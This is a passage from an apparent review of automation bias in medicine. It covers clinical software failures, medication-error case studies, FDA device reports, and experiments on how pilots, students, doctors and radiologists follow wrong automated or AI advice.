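| Defence | Active failure | Latent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order screen | The resident enters 160 without noticing the unit | The default unit changes the meaning of the number |
| Dose alert | The resident dismisses a correct warning | Frequent alerts that do not separate grave errors from trivial ones |
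| Pharmacist's approval | The pharmacist approves the order | He is checking a number he asked for himself |
| Check on packing | None | The hospital has removed the pharmacist's check on the robot |
| Barcode scan | None | The scan compares the packet with the order, so it cannot reveal a wrong order |
| Nurse's own judgement | The nurse gives the tablets despite her doubts | An unfamiliar ward and form of the drug, and a busy senior nurse |

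In Reason's terms, the resident's entry was probably a slip, and closing the alert was a mistake. The mistake was understandable because these alerts usually did not matter. The nurse followed the barcode procedure properly, unlike many of the nurses van der Veen and colleagues observed in Dutch hospitals, but doing so made things worse because it appeared to settle her doubts.

Hospitals may count the pharmacist's approval, the sealed packet and the barcode scan as three safeguards. In this case, the packet and the scan only matched the mistaken order that the pharmacist had approved. Leveson's objection that barriers are often not independent applies well here.

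The staff also misjudged which parts of the software to trust. The resident ignored a correct alert, and the nurse relied on a scan that added no new information. Advice to trust computers less would have helped the nurse, but it might have made the resident dismiss the alert even faster.

### What the investigation can support

In a passage reprinted by Longreads, Wachter applies the Swiss cheese model to the overdose and writes that analysis after a terrible accident virtually always finds that several layers failed. This is to be expected, because an error that reaches a patient must already have got past every safeguard in its way. The missing evidence is the similar orders that pharmacists and nurses stopped.

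Wachter also argues that many of the new holes in the defenses against error were not caused by computer error. That is a fair account of the robot, but it understates the role of the order screen, on which the same three digits could mean one tablet or 39. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support, separates errors that the screen's design encourages from errors in the decision-support software itself. The overdose belongs mainly to the first group, so a test that checked only whether the program multiplied correctly would have missed the problem.

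The case also contains a shifted error, one that a tool creates while removing others. Wachter told Seegert's audience that a handwritten order would have given only the drug, the number of pills and how often to take them, with no unit for a computer to misapply. But pharmacists misread handwriting, sometimes with fatal results. Wachter still thinks computers make care safer overall, and says he would avoid a hospital without them. One overdose can show that computerised ordering creates new errors, but not whether they outnumber the old ones.

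Details also change as people retell the story. Seegert gives the boy's age as 12, which hardly matters, but EyeWorld reports that the pharmacist wrote the prescription, which attributes the first active failure to a different person. Even the first-hand accounts came from people who already knew the outcome. The nurse began to cry after telling Wachter she had thought the boy was a good kid for taking all the pills.

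### Diltiazem for Dilantin

The nurse in San Francisco had only her own doubts as a reason to question the computer. In a Canadian case, a nurse accepted the machine's version even though she had a correct written record in front of her.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article by the medication-safety institute ISMP in the magazine PSQH, describes an elderly patient who came into hospital with new seizures. A doctor handwrote an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A member of the pharmacy staff had to enter the order in the pharmacy computer so that the ward could get the drug from an automated cabinet overnight. This meant typing "dil" and choosing from a list of both brand and generic names. After being interrupted, the staff member instead chose diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, also at 300 mg.

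On the ward, staff had copied the order correctly onto the patient's medication record, and a nurse had checked it. The nurse who went to the cabinet noticed that its display did not match the record but trusted the display. The patient got one dose of long-acting diltiazem instead of the anti-seizure drug. By morning, the patient's blood pressure and heart rate had dropped significantly, and staff discovered the error.

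ISMP attributes both errors to automation bias. This explanation fits the nurse, who chose the electronic source over a conflicting one without finding out which was right. It fits the pharmacy worker less well, because the computer had only listed diltiazem near Dilantin, not recommended it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* calls this a cursor or picklist error and says such errors date back to the first computers. The distinction affects the remedy, since a better list would help prevent picklist errors but would not teach anyone to question what a cabinet displays. The nurse may not have realised that the display depended on what a colleague had typed a few hours earlier.

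The same commentary describes a nurse who gave an unusually high dose of insulin because the technology indicated it. She was suspicious of the dose but acted on that suspicion only after giving it, when she measured the patient's blood sugar and gave glucose in time.

### Rules that stopped working

The overdose and the diltiazem case were discovered because patients became ill. It is much harder to notice when software fails to produce a warning. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults in the reminders that doctors saw at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It estimated the size of each fault by comparing the number of alerts during the fault with a trend fitted to normal days, allowing for weekends.

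| Reminder | What broke | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
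| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a server restarted | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Amiodarone controls the heart's rhythm but often disturbs the thyroid, so the hospital used reminders for a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099. Patients already taking it kept the old code, and their reminders continued. New patients got the new code, which the reminder rule did not recognise. They were not due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders declined slowly as earlier patients stopped the drug and new ones started. Wright discovered the problem by chance when the reminder did not appear for his test patients during a demonstration of the system. Staff fixed it the next day.

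The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had dwindled and stopped in 2009, then returned in 2011, while those for children of one, three and four continued as usual. The official record of changes had no entry for this rule since 2006. A fault in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits, so the researchers had old backup tapes restored. The tapes showed that somebody had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status and left both blank. The program treated a blank condition as false, so no two-year-old qualified for a reminder. Somebody later removed the conditions, also without recording the change.

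Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit another rule and opened this one by mistake. If so, a slip made in an office created a latent condition that lasted more than two years. A doctor who then forgot the test would have made an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the software did not signal it.

Users noticed the two faults that produced extra alerts much faster. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders for a mammogram and a cervical smear, and many doctors complained immediately. Users also reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, although engineers needed weeks to find the cause. A mammogram reminder for a baby boy is hard to miss, whereas a record with a missing lead reminder looks exactly like that of a child who has recently had the test.

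The number of missing alerts does not show how many patients were harmed. Far fewer than 176,708 children missed a reminder, because the same reminder can appear several times in one visit. Massachusetts law also requires regular lead tests, and some doctors presumably ordered them without prompting. Wright and colleagues did not measure how many children went untested. Their method also finds failures only in rules that once worked, because a rule that was wrong from its first day would cause no sudden drop in the graph.

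Brigham and Women's had written its own record system, so commercial systems might not fail in the same way. Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 11 had four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, which is a poor way to find missing alerts, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached clinicians. People with a malfunction to describe may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that the problem occurs elsewhere than of how common it is.

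Later work suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, often after updates to codes or software. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine cases involving how a drug enters the body, including false and missing alerts. A common cause was a rule that included forms of a drug that do not reach the rest of the body. The eye surgeons interviewed by EyeWorld described a similar problem, in which eye drops set off warnings meant for blood-pressure medicines with the same ingredient.

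A rule can also become wrong without anyone changing it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* includes changes in clinical recommendations and hospital policy among the causes of malfunction. The program still does what its designers intended, which is now out of date.

### Reports to the FDA

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report suspected device-related deaths and injuries, as well as potentially dangerous malfunctions, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency publishes the reports in its MAUDE database, which also includes reports from clinicians and patients. Some decision-support software counts as a medical device, including many programs that use machine learning, meaning they learn patterns from data instead of following rules that people wrote.

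At least 266 reports about machine-learning devices reached the database between January 2015 and October 2021. About 82% concerned the data going into the device, and most of these described equipment that failed to capture any data, such as a scanner that stopped halfway. Only 25 reports (9%) mainly concerned an algorithm that processed its data wrongly. But one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly because of mechanical faults. Without that machine, algorithm errors would make up roughly 30% of the total, so the 9% figure is weak evidence that algorithms are reliable.

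Only 18 of the reports (7%) described problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Misuse may be more dangerous. The difference may also reflect the reporting rules, because a manufacturer must report a malfunction that could have hurt someone even if it didn't, whereas a person who misuses a device without consequences has little reason to tell the FDA.

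Five of the reports about use came from people who had taken a heart tracing at home during a heart attack. The device reported a normal rhythm, which can be true during a heart attack. It was designed to detect rhythm disorders and could not detect heart attacks, as its labelling stated. One person delayed seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer classed these events as user errors, which is correct on a narrow reading. But a designer could have foreseen that a frightened person with chest pain would use a "normal" result to decide whether to seek help. In Reason's terms, the wording of the result is a latent condition, even if the algorithm was right every time.

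Many reports contain too little detail to distinguish the algorithm's role from other causes. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use machine learning. It classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI, while another 148 (35%) did not contain enough information to tell. The true share could therefore be as high as 60%, or well below 25%, since "potentially" is a broad category.

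Better coding would help only partly. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports up to August 2024 with an international scheme that has 27 main categories of device problem. One category covers both ordinary software and AI systems, so at that level a frozen screen and a missed tumour can receive the same code.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* makes a more basic criticism of the database. It examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found missing, vague and misleading entries. The reports also omitted the risks the paper considers most important, such as training data from patients unlike those on whom hospitals use the device. A nurse who reports one wrong score is unlikely to know about this mismatch, because she sees one patient and it usually becomes apparent only when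 someone compares results across many.

Error rates cannot be calculated from MAUDE because it does not record how often people use each device. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of an unrelated device for sealing arteries, lists this among the database's general weaknesses, along with the difficulty of proving that a device caused the harm. It also notes that manufacturers may be biased when they investigate their own products. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports on machine-learning devices. In a separate count, only 36 of about 690 cleared AI devices had any adverse event reports. The rest may be safe or rarely used, or their problems may not have been reported.

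### Errors that leave no report

Hospital reporting has the same gap. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 120 sentinel events related to health information technology. Sentinel events are the most serious kind, such as deaths and severe injuries. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 33% of the errors involved the interface between people and computers, 24% workflow and communication, and 23% clinical content. These percentages are useful for choosing where to look, but the total, about three a month nationwide, is almost certainly far too low because hospitals' own reporting systems miss so much harm.

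Omission errors are especially unlikely to be reported. If a sepsis alarm stays silent and a patient dies, the record shows a death from illness, which is common, and contains no alert for anyone to question. A clinician would have to suspect that the software should have responded and then ask someone to check. David Bates, one of Wright's co-authors, told Health Data Management in *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* that the known malfunctions were the "tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but the number of malfunctions people have noticed can't establish how many there are in total.

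Hospitals can find some of these omissions by entering dangerous orders on purpose. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, runs such a test with simulated prescriptions. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (2016), hospitals' ordering systems failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones in 2015. The testers know how many dangerous orders they entered, so they can calculate a failure rate, which incident reports don't allow. The rate covers only the software, however, and a pharmacist might have stopped many of the orders it missed.

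## Laboratory research on over-reliance on automation

To study over-reliance, psychologists give volunteers an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how often the volunteers notice. If another group does the same task without the aid, the researchers can tell whether the aid caused the errors or the task was just hard, a comparison that isn't available to someone investigating an accident afterward.

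### Bainbridge's ironies

Many of the ideas behind these experiments come from work on factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. This leaves the operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hardest. They must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

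Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something unusual is wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

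Even highly motivated people can monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators may also have no good basis for judging the computer's decisions, since the company probably installed it because it makes better decisions than they do.

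The paper is an argument with a few supporting studies, and it also includes one that found a problem other than over-reliance. In a 1980 experiment by Ephrath, people did worse with a computer aid because they kept making every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. If anything, they relied on the aid too little to benefit from it.

### Misuse, disuse and trust

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with automation. Use is the decision to switch it on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is designers or managers automating a task without enough regard for the people who must work with the result.

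In the antibiotic overdose in San Francisco, the nurse's reliance on the barcode scan was misuse, and the resident's dismissal of a correct alert was disuse. Dropping the pharmacist's check on the robot looks like abuse. So does burying a serious warning among trivial ones, and this abuse by managers probably caused the resident's disuse.

John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people misuse automation when they trust it more than its capabilities warrant, and neglect it (disuse) when they trust it less. Designers should therefore aim for trust that matches the system's reliability, which sometimes means reducing users' trust. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* draws on their account and gives the extreme example of systems that fail once in ten million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much.

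Matching trust to reliability is harder with clinical software because its reliability depends on the patients. The imaginary sepsis alarm was right roughly one time in three on one ward and one time in twelve on another. A nurse who worked on both would need to trust it more on the first ward than on the second.

### Complacency and automation bias

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. For example, a nurse would be complacent if she stopped looking in on confused or feverish patients because the sepsis alarm was silent, and one of them deteriorated unseen.

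It is hard to say how often she should check. With the imaginary alarm, she would have to assess an average of 172 patients who had no alert to find one with sepsis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each assessment takes and which other patients would have to wait. Calling her complacent only because she missed a case is judging her by the outcome. A fair test needs a standard for checking that is set beforehand, which is much easier to arrange in a laboratory than on a ward.

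Automation bias concerns the decision itself. The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead to errors of commission or omission.

A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice. Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a diagnosis with the tracing. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of printouts that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots.

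A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a cancer because a detection program has not marked it.

Omission errors can come from complacency as well as from automation bias, since a person may miss a problem either because they never looked for it or because they took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. Commission errors are clearer evidence of automation bias, because the person acted on the system's advice.

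### The simulated flights

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on over-reliance on automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, an automated aid displayed a message whenever they needed to press a button.

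The flights contained 100 events. The aid displayed no message for six of them and a wrong message for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges never were.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent when it should have given a message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
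| Aid's message wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the rows above it from the total.)

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce. Those without it missed an average of 0.18, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong messages, although a glance at the gauge or map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

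But the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 events it got right. On these figures, each event the aid got wrong added about four times as many errors as each event it got right prevented. An aid like this would therefore be worth having if it was right on more than about 80% of events. That estimate assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as much, and that all errors are equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine.

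Too much trust does not explain these errors well. The students who used the aid guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges did make more errors, but they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they knew they had made.

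In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students work either alone or in pairs. In each pair, a co-pilot shared responsibility for noticing events and also had multiplication problems to do. Skitka detected no difference in omission or commission errors between pairs and people working alone. This is discouraging for hospitals that treat a second checker as a separate safeguard, at least where both people can see the same automated message.

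### Attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and explained both by attention. They found complacency when people had several things to do at once and manual tasks competed with the automated one. For example, someone who has to correct a joystick constantly will spend less time checking gauges that seem to need no intervention. People can do this without being lazy, and it is a sensible way to divide attention until the aid fails.

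The flight results only partly support this explanation. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, although they should have done better if the aid had simply freed attention for the joystick. They also reported working just as hard.

In experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, some participants followed a wrong recommendation even after looking up all the information that would have shown it was wrong. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Manzey's group suggested that automation leads people to put less mental effort into the information they look up.

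False memories can hide over-reliance on automation after the event. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. When the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" seeing signs they would have expected but that had not been there. A clinician who tells an investigator that the patient's other results fitted the computer's diagnosis may be sincere but mistaken in the same way.

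Parasuraman and Manzey's model combines characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation, all of which affect each other. It is a good guide to what experimenters should vary. But with so many interactions, the model can fit almost any result, and it is of little use for predicting how many errors a hospital's staff will miss.

### Why reliable systems fail unnoticed

People generally catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable. Checks of a very reliable system almost always turn out to be unnecessary, so people gradually check less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures as reliability fell, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), reports Madhavan's estimate that an aid with less than about 70% reliability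 makes performance worse or falls out of use.

A more accurate tool can make patients safer even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors, so it does not follow that hospitals should prefer worse software. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10% of patients and clinicians catch half of its errors, so that errors reach 5% of patients. A better tool is wrong about only 1%, but clinicians have come to trust it and catch just a tenth of its errors. Errors now reach 0.9% of patients.

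The better tool becomes dangerous if it suddenly gets worse, perhaps because the hospital changes its scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. If its error rate rises to 10% and clinicians still catch only a tenth of its errors, 9% of patients are affected, nearly twice as many as with the poor tool. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this could happen with software that learns from data. A normally reliable program receives an image unlike those it learned from and rates the risk of cancer as low with apparent confidence, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Bainbridge had already argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

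### Workload and the difficulty of checking

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, only six of them in health care, and found that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task. Many human-factors researchers had believed that it occurred only when people had several tasks at once, as pilots do. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and people had difficulty verifying whether the automation was right. A doctor who wants to check a suggested diagnosis may have to examine the patient again, order a test and wait for the result, whereas a pilot can check a warning against a gauge in a second. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because few of them reported whether the difference from an unaided group was statistically significant.

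The effect of workload is less consistent. Goddard found studies in which a heavier workload increased reliance on automation, but also one by Xu in which people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. How a system presents information also seems to matter. Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitored a system less well when they had to remember the critical values for several kinds of raw number than when they watched gauges with the danger zones marked. Many hospital records present information more like the raw numbers than the gauges.

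### Heart tracings and mammograms

The medical software in the early experiments mostly followed rules that people had written or marked shapes on an image. Hospitals now use very different programs, so the error rates from those experiments are out of date, although the same mechanisms may still cause errors.

Goddard combined four studies of people who received wrong computer output. Three tested doctors reading ECGs with or without a printed interpretation. Participants made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After weighting the studies, she estimated that the wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (margin of error 11% to 44%).

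The 42% matters as much as the 26%. Most of the people who agreed with a wrong printout would probably have made the same error without it, because a tracing that a computer misreads can also mislead a doctor. Counting every agreement as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem. The fourth study also fits the group poorly, because it compared nurses' ability to find errors in computerised and handwritten orders for children's infusions, which is not quite the same as following advice.

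A more direct sign of harm is a person who has the right answer, consults the computer, and changes to a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported this, in 6% to 11% of cases. None had a control group, so some people might have changed their answers on a second look even without the computer. In two of the studies, clinicians were searching for information and could have misread a correct source. In all the studies for which Goddard gives both figures, changes from wrong to right were more common than changes from right to wrong. Friedman's diagnostic programs, for example, led doctors to the right answer in 12% of cases and away from it in 6%.

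Mammography produced some of the first evidence of omission errors in medicine. Computer-aided detection programs mark areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied how wrong output from such a program affected the people reading the films. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, cite this work as evidence that readers miss cancers when the computer gives no prompt. Readers can easily take an unmarked area as a sign that all is well. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine indicates that a case is normal.

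Other mammography studies had different results. Goddard lists four in which wrong output reduced both sensitivity and specificity, and four in which the programs helped readers find more cancers but also led to more false alarms. Some studies found no automation bias. Moberg, who ran one of these, explained that most of the program's false marks were in places that would not have fooled a human reader, so they were easy to dismiss. If that is right, the most dangerous software errors are the plausible ones, and a program could become harder to supervise as its errors become more like a radiologist's.

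### Goddard's general practitioners

Goddard then ran her own experiment, in which 26 British general practitioners each chose a drug for 20 invented patients, saw advice from a simulated program, and could then change their answer. She set the advice to be right 70% of the time, so it was correct in 364 cases and incorrect in 156.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 68 of the 520 cases (13.1%) and a right answer to a wrong one in 27 (5.2%). Fifteen of the 26 doctors made at least one harmful change.

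If the doctors had accepted all the advice, they would have scored 70%. They lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so in Parasuraman and Riley's terms disuse was the larger problem. They also seem to have had trouble telling good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, 72% were improvements, about what one would expect from advice that is right 70% of the time.

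Doctors with more years of experience changed their answers less often. They also made fewer harmful changes, but that difference could have been due to chance. Doctors with more trust in the program changed their answers more often, but two of the four doctors who called it unreliable still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Doctors did not make significantly more harmful changes on harder cases.

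The experiment was small and the doctors were not typical. Goddard's main round of recruitment invited 3,005 people by email, but only 119 opened the message. Those who took part may have been unusually interested in this kind of software.

### Lyell and Coiera's medical students

Lyell and colleagues used alerts, which are more common in hospitals than advice on which drug to choose. In their study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated ordering program. Every list of requested drugs contained one that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out.

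Each student had no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, the program gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false one about a safe drug. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the program's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
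|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts reduced the total number of prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8%, and wrong alerts increased it by 86.6%. Comparing these percentages does not show whether alerts are worthwhile, because the program was wrong for half of the patients for whom it was switched on, and each time it failed in both ways at once. In a hospital, the balance would depend on how often the program failed like this.

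Neither interruptions nor longer lists of drugs made a significant difference to automation bias, but the tests of both were fairly weak. Students who had no alerts missed about as many dangerous drugs on long lists as on short ones, so the long lists may not have been hard enough. After an interruption, students could still see the half-finished order on the screen and tell where they had left off.

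The program also recorded when each student opened the drug reference, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these records to see whether students had checked. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their working time in it without alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who did not open the relevant page were more likely to accept a false alert and to miss the dangerous drug when the program failed to warn them. The study did not randomly assign students to check more or less, so careless students may have both checked less and made more errors. But carelessness cannot explain why the same students checked less when they had alerts.

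Participants often missed the dangerous drug even after opening the page that would have identified it. This happened to 46% of participants when the alerts were wrong and 35% when there were no alerts, which suggests that much of "looking but not seeing" has nothing to do with automation. Some students may not have understood what they read. In a related analysis, students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower mental load than those who did not, which fits Manzey's idea of reduced effort better than the idea of mental overload. The researchers found no such difference for false alerts.

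### From pilots and students to clinicians

There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to experienced clinicians. The students in both sets of experiments knew nobody would be hurt. Medical students also know less about drugs than senior doctors, who might spot a dangerous prescription without an alert or a reference book. Lyell and colleagues say their experiment cannot show how common automation bias is in practice.

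Another difference between the cockpit experiments and medicine, which may matter more, is that Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so following a message that contradicted them was clearly an error. Clinicians have no such gauge and their own impression of a patient is fallible, so a doctor who defers to a program with a good record may be making a reasonable choice that turns out badly. This makes automation bias harder to identify in medicine, and probably makes wrong advice harder to reject.

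Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation misled clinicians who were treating real patients. More recently, wrong advice about mammograms misled radiologists with long experience less often than beginners, but still often. It seems safe to expect over-reliance among clinicians, but the laboratory rates are a poor guide to its frequency because experimenters make their software fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

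Besides attention and trust, newer research has identified other influences on over-reliance, including how much users know about AI and how hard they find the software's explanations to follow. People may also take a chatbot's fluent, confident prose as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

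## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Much of the laboratory research on over-reliance studied pilots and students, and the medical software it tested is now old. More recent experiments give practising clinicians advice that comes, or seems to come, from modern AI.

Researchers show each clinician a series of images or vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient), along with suggestions presented as an AI's. They make some of the suggestions wrong without telling the clinicians which. Often the researchers write the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, so that they can control the errors.

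To measure the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know how accurate clinicians are without advice. Suppose that clinicians diagnose 60% of cases correctly on their own, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. An experiment that compares only correct and wrong advice will find a gap of 40 percentage points. Only 20 of those points are harm from the wrong advice, and the other 20 are the benefit of correct advice.

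### Radiologists and mammograms

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

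| Radiologists | Correct rating when the AI was right | Correct rating when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, very experienced radiologists correctly rated only five or six of the 12 mammograms on average.

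These gaps overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly on their own. A wrong category also does not always affect the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation with trainee radiologists, groups categories 1 and 2 together because both mean the breast looks benign. The percentages in the table count all wrong categories equally, although a radiologist whom the AI leads from 1 to 2 has made a harmless error and one who moves from 4 to 2 may leave a cancer untreated.

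### Physicians and a chatbot

Diagnosing a patient from a written history is more open-ended than choosing a mammogram rating from a short list, and a chatbot's advice on a diagnosis comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

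The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half the physicians could see unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the other half could see recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six vignettes. The physicians could also consult their usual reference sources, and nobody had to use the chatbot. About 70% of each group chose to look at its advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

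Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then marked the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

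The wrong advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the affected cases, because the average seems to include the three vignettes with correct advice. It also includes physicians who never looked at the chatbot's answer and so could not have been misled by it.

However, the comparison group received good advice instead of no advice, so part of the 14-point gap may come from missing good advice rather than from receiving wrong advice. An earlier randomised trial suggests that this part is small. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If good advice adds so little, most of the loss in Qazi's trial was harm from the wrong advice. The two trials used different physicians and cases, so this is only a rough guide.

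The course clearly did not make the physicians immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because everyone in the trial had taken it.

### Physicians who did not learn from outcomes

Clinicians in a hospital also see what happens to their patients, so they might gradually notice if the software was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians they recruited through an online survey platform.

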